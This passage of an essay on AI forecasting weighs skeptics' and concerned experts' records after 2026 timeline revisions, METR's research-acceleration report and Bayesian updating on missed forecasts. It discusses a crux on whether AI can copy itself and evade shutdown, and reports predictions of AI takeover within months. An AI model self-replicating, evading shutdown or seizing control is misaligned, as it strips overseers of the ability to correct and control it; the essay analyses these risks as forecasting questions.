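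The dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

In August 2026, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

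The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 below 4%.

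Others revised their predicted dates in the same month. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many skeptics remain.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. METR's report covers how fast AI can speed up AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually think progress will slow at a later step, for example because data from other fields is hard to collect, and METR's report has no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused much of the acceleration. These are good reasons to doubt the new dates, but they don't make the earlier forecasts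 of benchmark scores any more accurate.

### From speed to danger

None of these misses is directly about catastrophe. For a rough separation of speed from danger, assume that only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median skeptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Almost all of their disagreement is about the risk if it does arrive. Dividing each overall risk estimate by the matching chance of arrival puts that risk at about 0.13% for the skeptic and 22.7% for the concerned participant. If both became certain that powerful AI would arrive, their overall estimates would rise only to those figures, and the gap between them would widen slightly.

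A skeptic can therefore accept every result in Todd's table and still expect society to cope. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of the main disagreements includes how well society will respond to dangerous AI, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, and whether killing everyone will remain difficult. In 2023 the median skeptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not AI learned to write long programs without bugs, so critics can't fairly accuse the skeptics of changing their terms after being wrong about coding.

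The reply is weaker for skeptics whose low estimate depends on timing. Asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, the median skeptic gave 7.6% before 2100 and another 12% for the following century. A skeptic who came to expect the same events a hundred years sooner would put the risk before 2100 at about 20%. The skeptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, so their forecasts could move much earlier. Faster progress can also make it harder for society to cope, because governments have less time to prepare. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a much higher risk of catastrophe if progress to 2030 is rapid than if it is slow.

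As of 2026, people have adapted to much better AI without large economic disruption, which gives the skeptics some support. That support is limited because the concerned camp mainly fears systems that can escape human control, and no one has yet had to cope with AI that surpasses top experts at everything.

Some skeptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. In quotations collected by Rosenberg and colleagues, one calls a 1% risk high, and another argues that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. For the second skeptic, which side has the better forecasting record matters little to what governments should do.

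### Where the 2030 cruxes stand

The main cruxes from 2023 remain open until 2030, and only a "yes" could have settled one by the end of 2026. The best convergent crux, the question expected to bring the two sides closest together, was whether testers would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. METR's report on Anthropic doesn't settle that question because it measured the pace of research.

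Even a positive finding might lead to a dispute about the wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary asked what the criterion on decentralized operation required. It could mean only that new copies start up when one fails, or that the system can infiltrate secured computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

A year without such a finding is weak evidence. Yael, the concerned participant in the study's example, gave it a 31.5% chance of happening before 2030. If that chance was spread evenly over the period and nothing has happened by the end of 2026, about 16% remains. Yael's estimate of the risk should then fall from 22.9% to about 21%. The estimate of Blake, the skeptic, would hardly change. If Yael expected most of the danger to come late in the decade, Yael's estimate should fall even less.

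Developments on the concerned group's cruxes have not been reassuring. Its median member would have been far less worried if experts had accepted a theoretical solution to alignment. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align the AI researcher they expect in 2027. Another crux was whether prominent alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano became more alarmed in November 2026, predicting that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and calling for a pause.

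The skeptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Superforecasters on the institute's current panel have raised their estimates of AI's impact, though not necessarily of its danger. Individual forecasters who publicly change their minds also tend to do so about AI's abilities. For example, de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and a year later judged that they were close.

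Outsiders can't easily check whether the 22 original participants have updated as they predicted, because Rosenberg and colleagues gave them invented names and standardized the spelling in their quotations to hide their identities. The institute could ask the same people for new forecasts, which would test their conditional forecasts years before any catastrophe could.

### When repeated misses count against a worldview

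The Forecasting Research Institute found that skeptics started partly from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid extinction seem unlikely. The same assumption would lead someone to expect slow progress in AI. If it produced both forecasts, then underestimating progress on benchmarks should lower confidence in the extinction forecast, though a skeptic may treat each missed benchmark forecast as a separate mistake with no bearing on extinction.

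How much near-term accuracy shows about the long term depends on whether the forecasting failures are independent. Suppose an observer thinks the risk from AI is either 20%, as the concerned worldview holds, or 0.12%, as the skeptical one holds. Let the tournament's experts represent the first view and its superforecasters the second. The observer then updates on the tournament's four AI results.

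| Initial weight on the concerned view | Risk before the results | Risk after, counted as one surprise | Risk after, counted as four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% |

The last column is too strong because, as noted above, the same advance in language models produced all four results. If forecasters miss again after seeing their earlier misses, that is better evidence of a persistent fault. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected AI to handle software tasks of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4 hours. According to Todd, AI had already passed three hours in April. Forecasters had corrected part of their error, and by then the two groups were making nearly the same forecast.

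That similarity limits what the misses can show about the camps, because a shared error doesn't favor either side. Experts' forecasts were also too slow, as were the AI Futures Project's in August 2026. The clean-energy results also show that assuming "the world changes slowly" sometimes gives better forecasts, so the evidence counts more against applying that assumption to AI than against the assumption in general.

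The table also assumes that people accept or reject each worldview as a whole. Someone could agree with one worldview that progress will be fast and with the other that the prospects for control are good, and benchmark results would then not change their estimate of the danger. Judging danger by track records requires questions about danger on which the camps give clearly different answers.

Few of the questions due by 2030 meet that standard. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute will score forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The question is also about how fast AI develops rather than how dangerous it is. The replication and shutdown test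 is closer to the danger, but a positive finding would favor Yael over Blake by only 2.1 to 1, and a negative one would favor Blake by 1.24 to 1.
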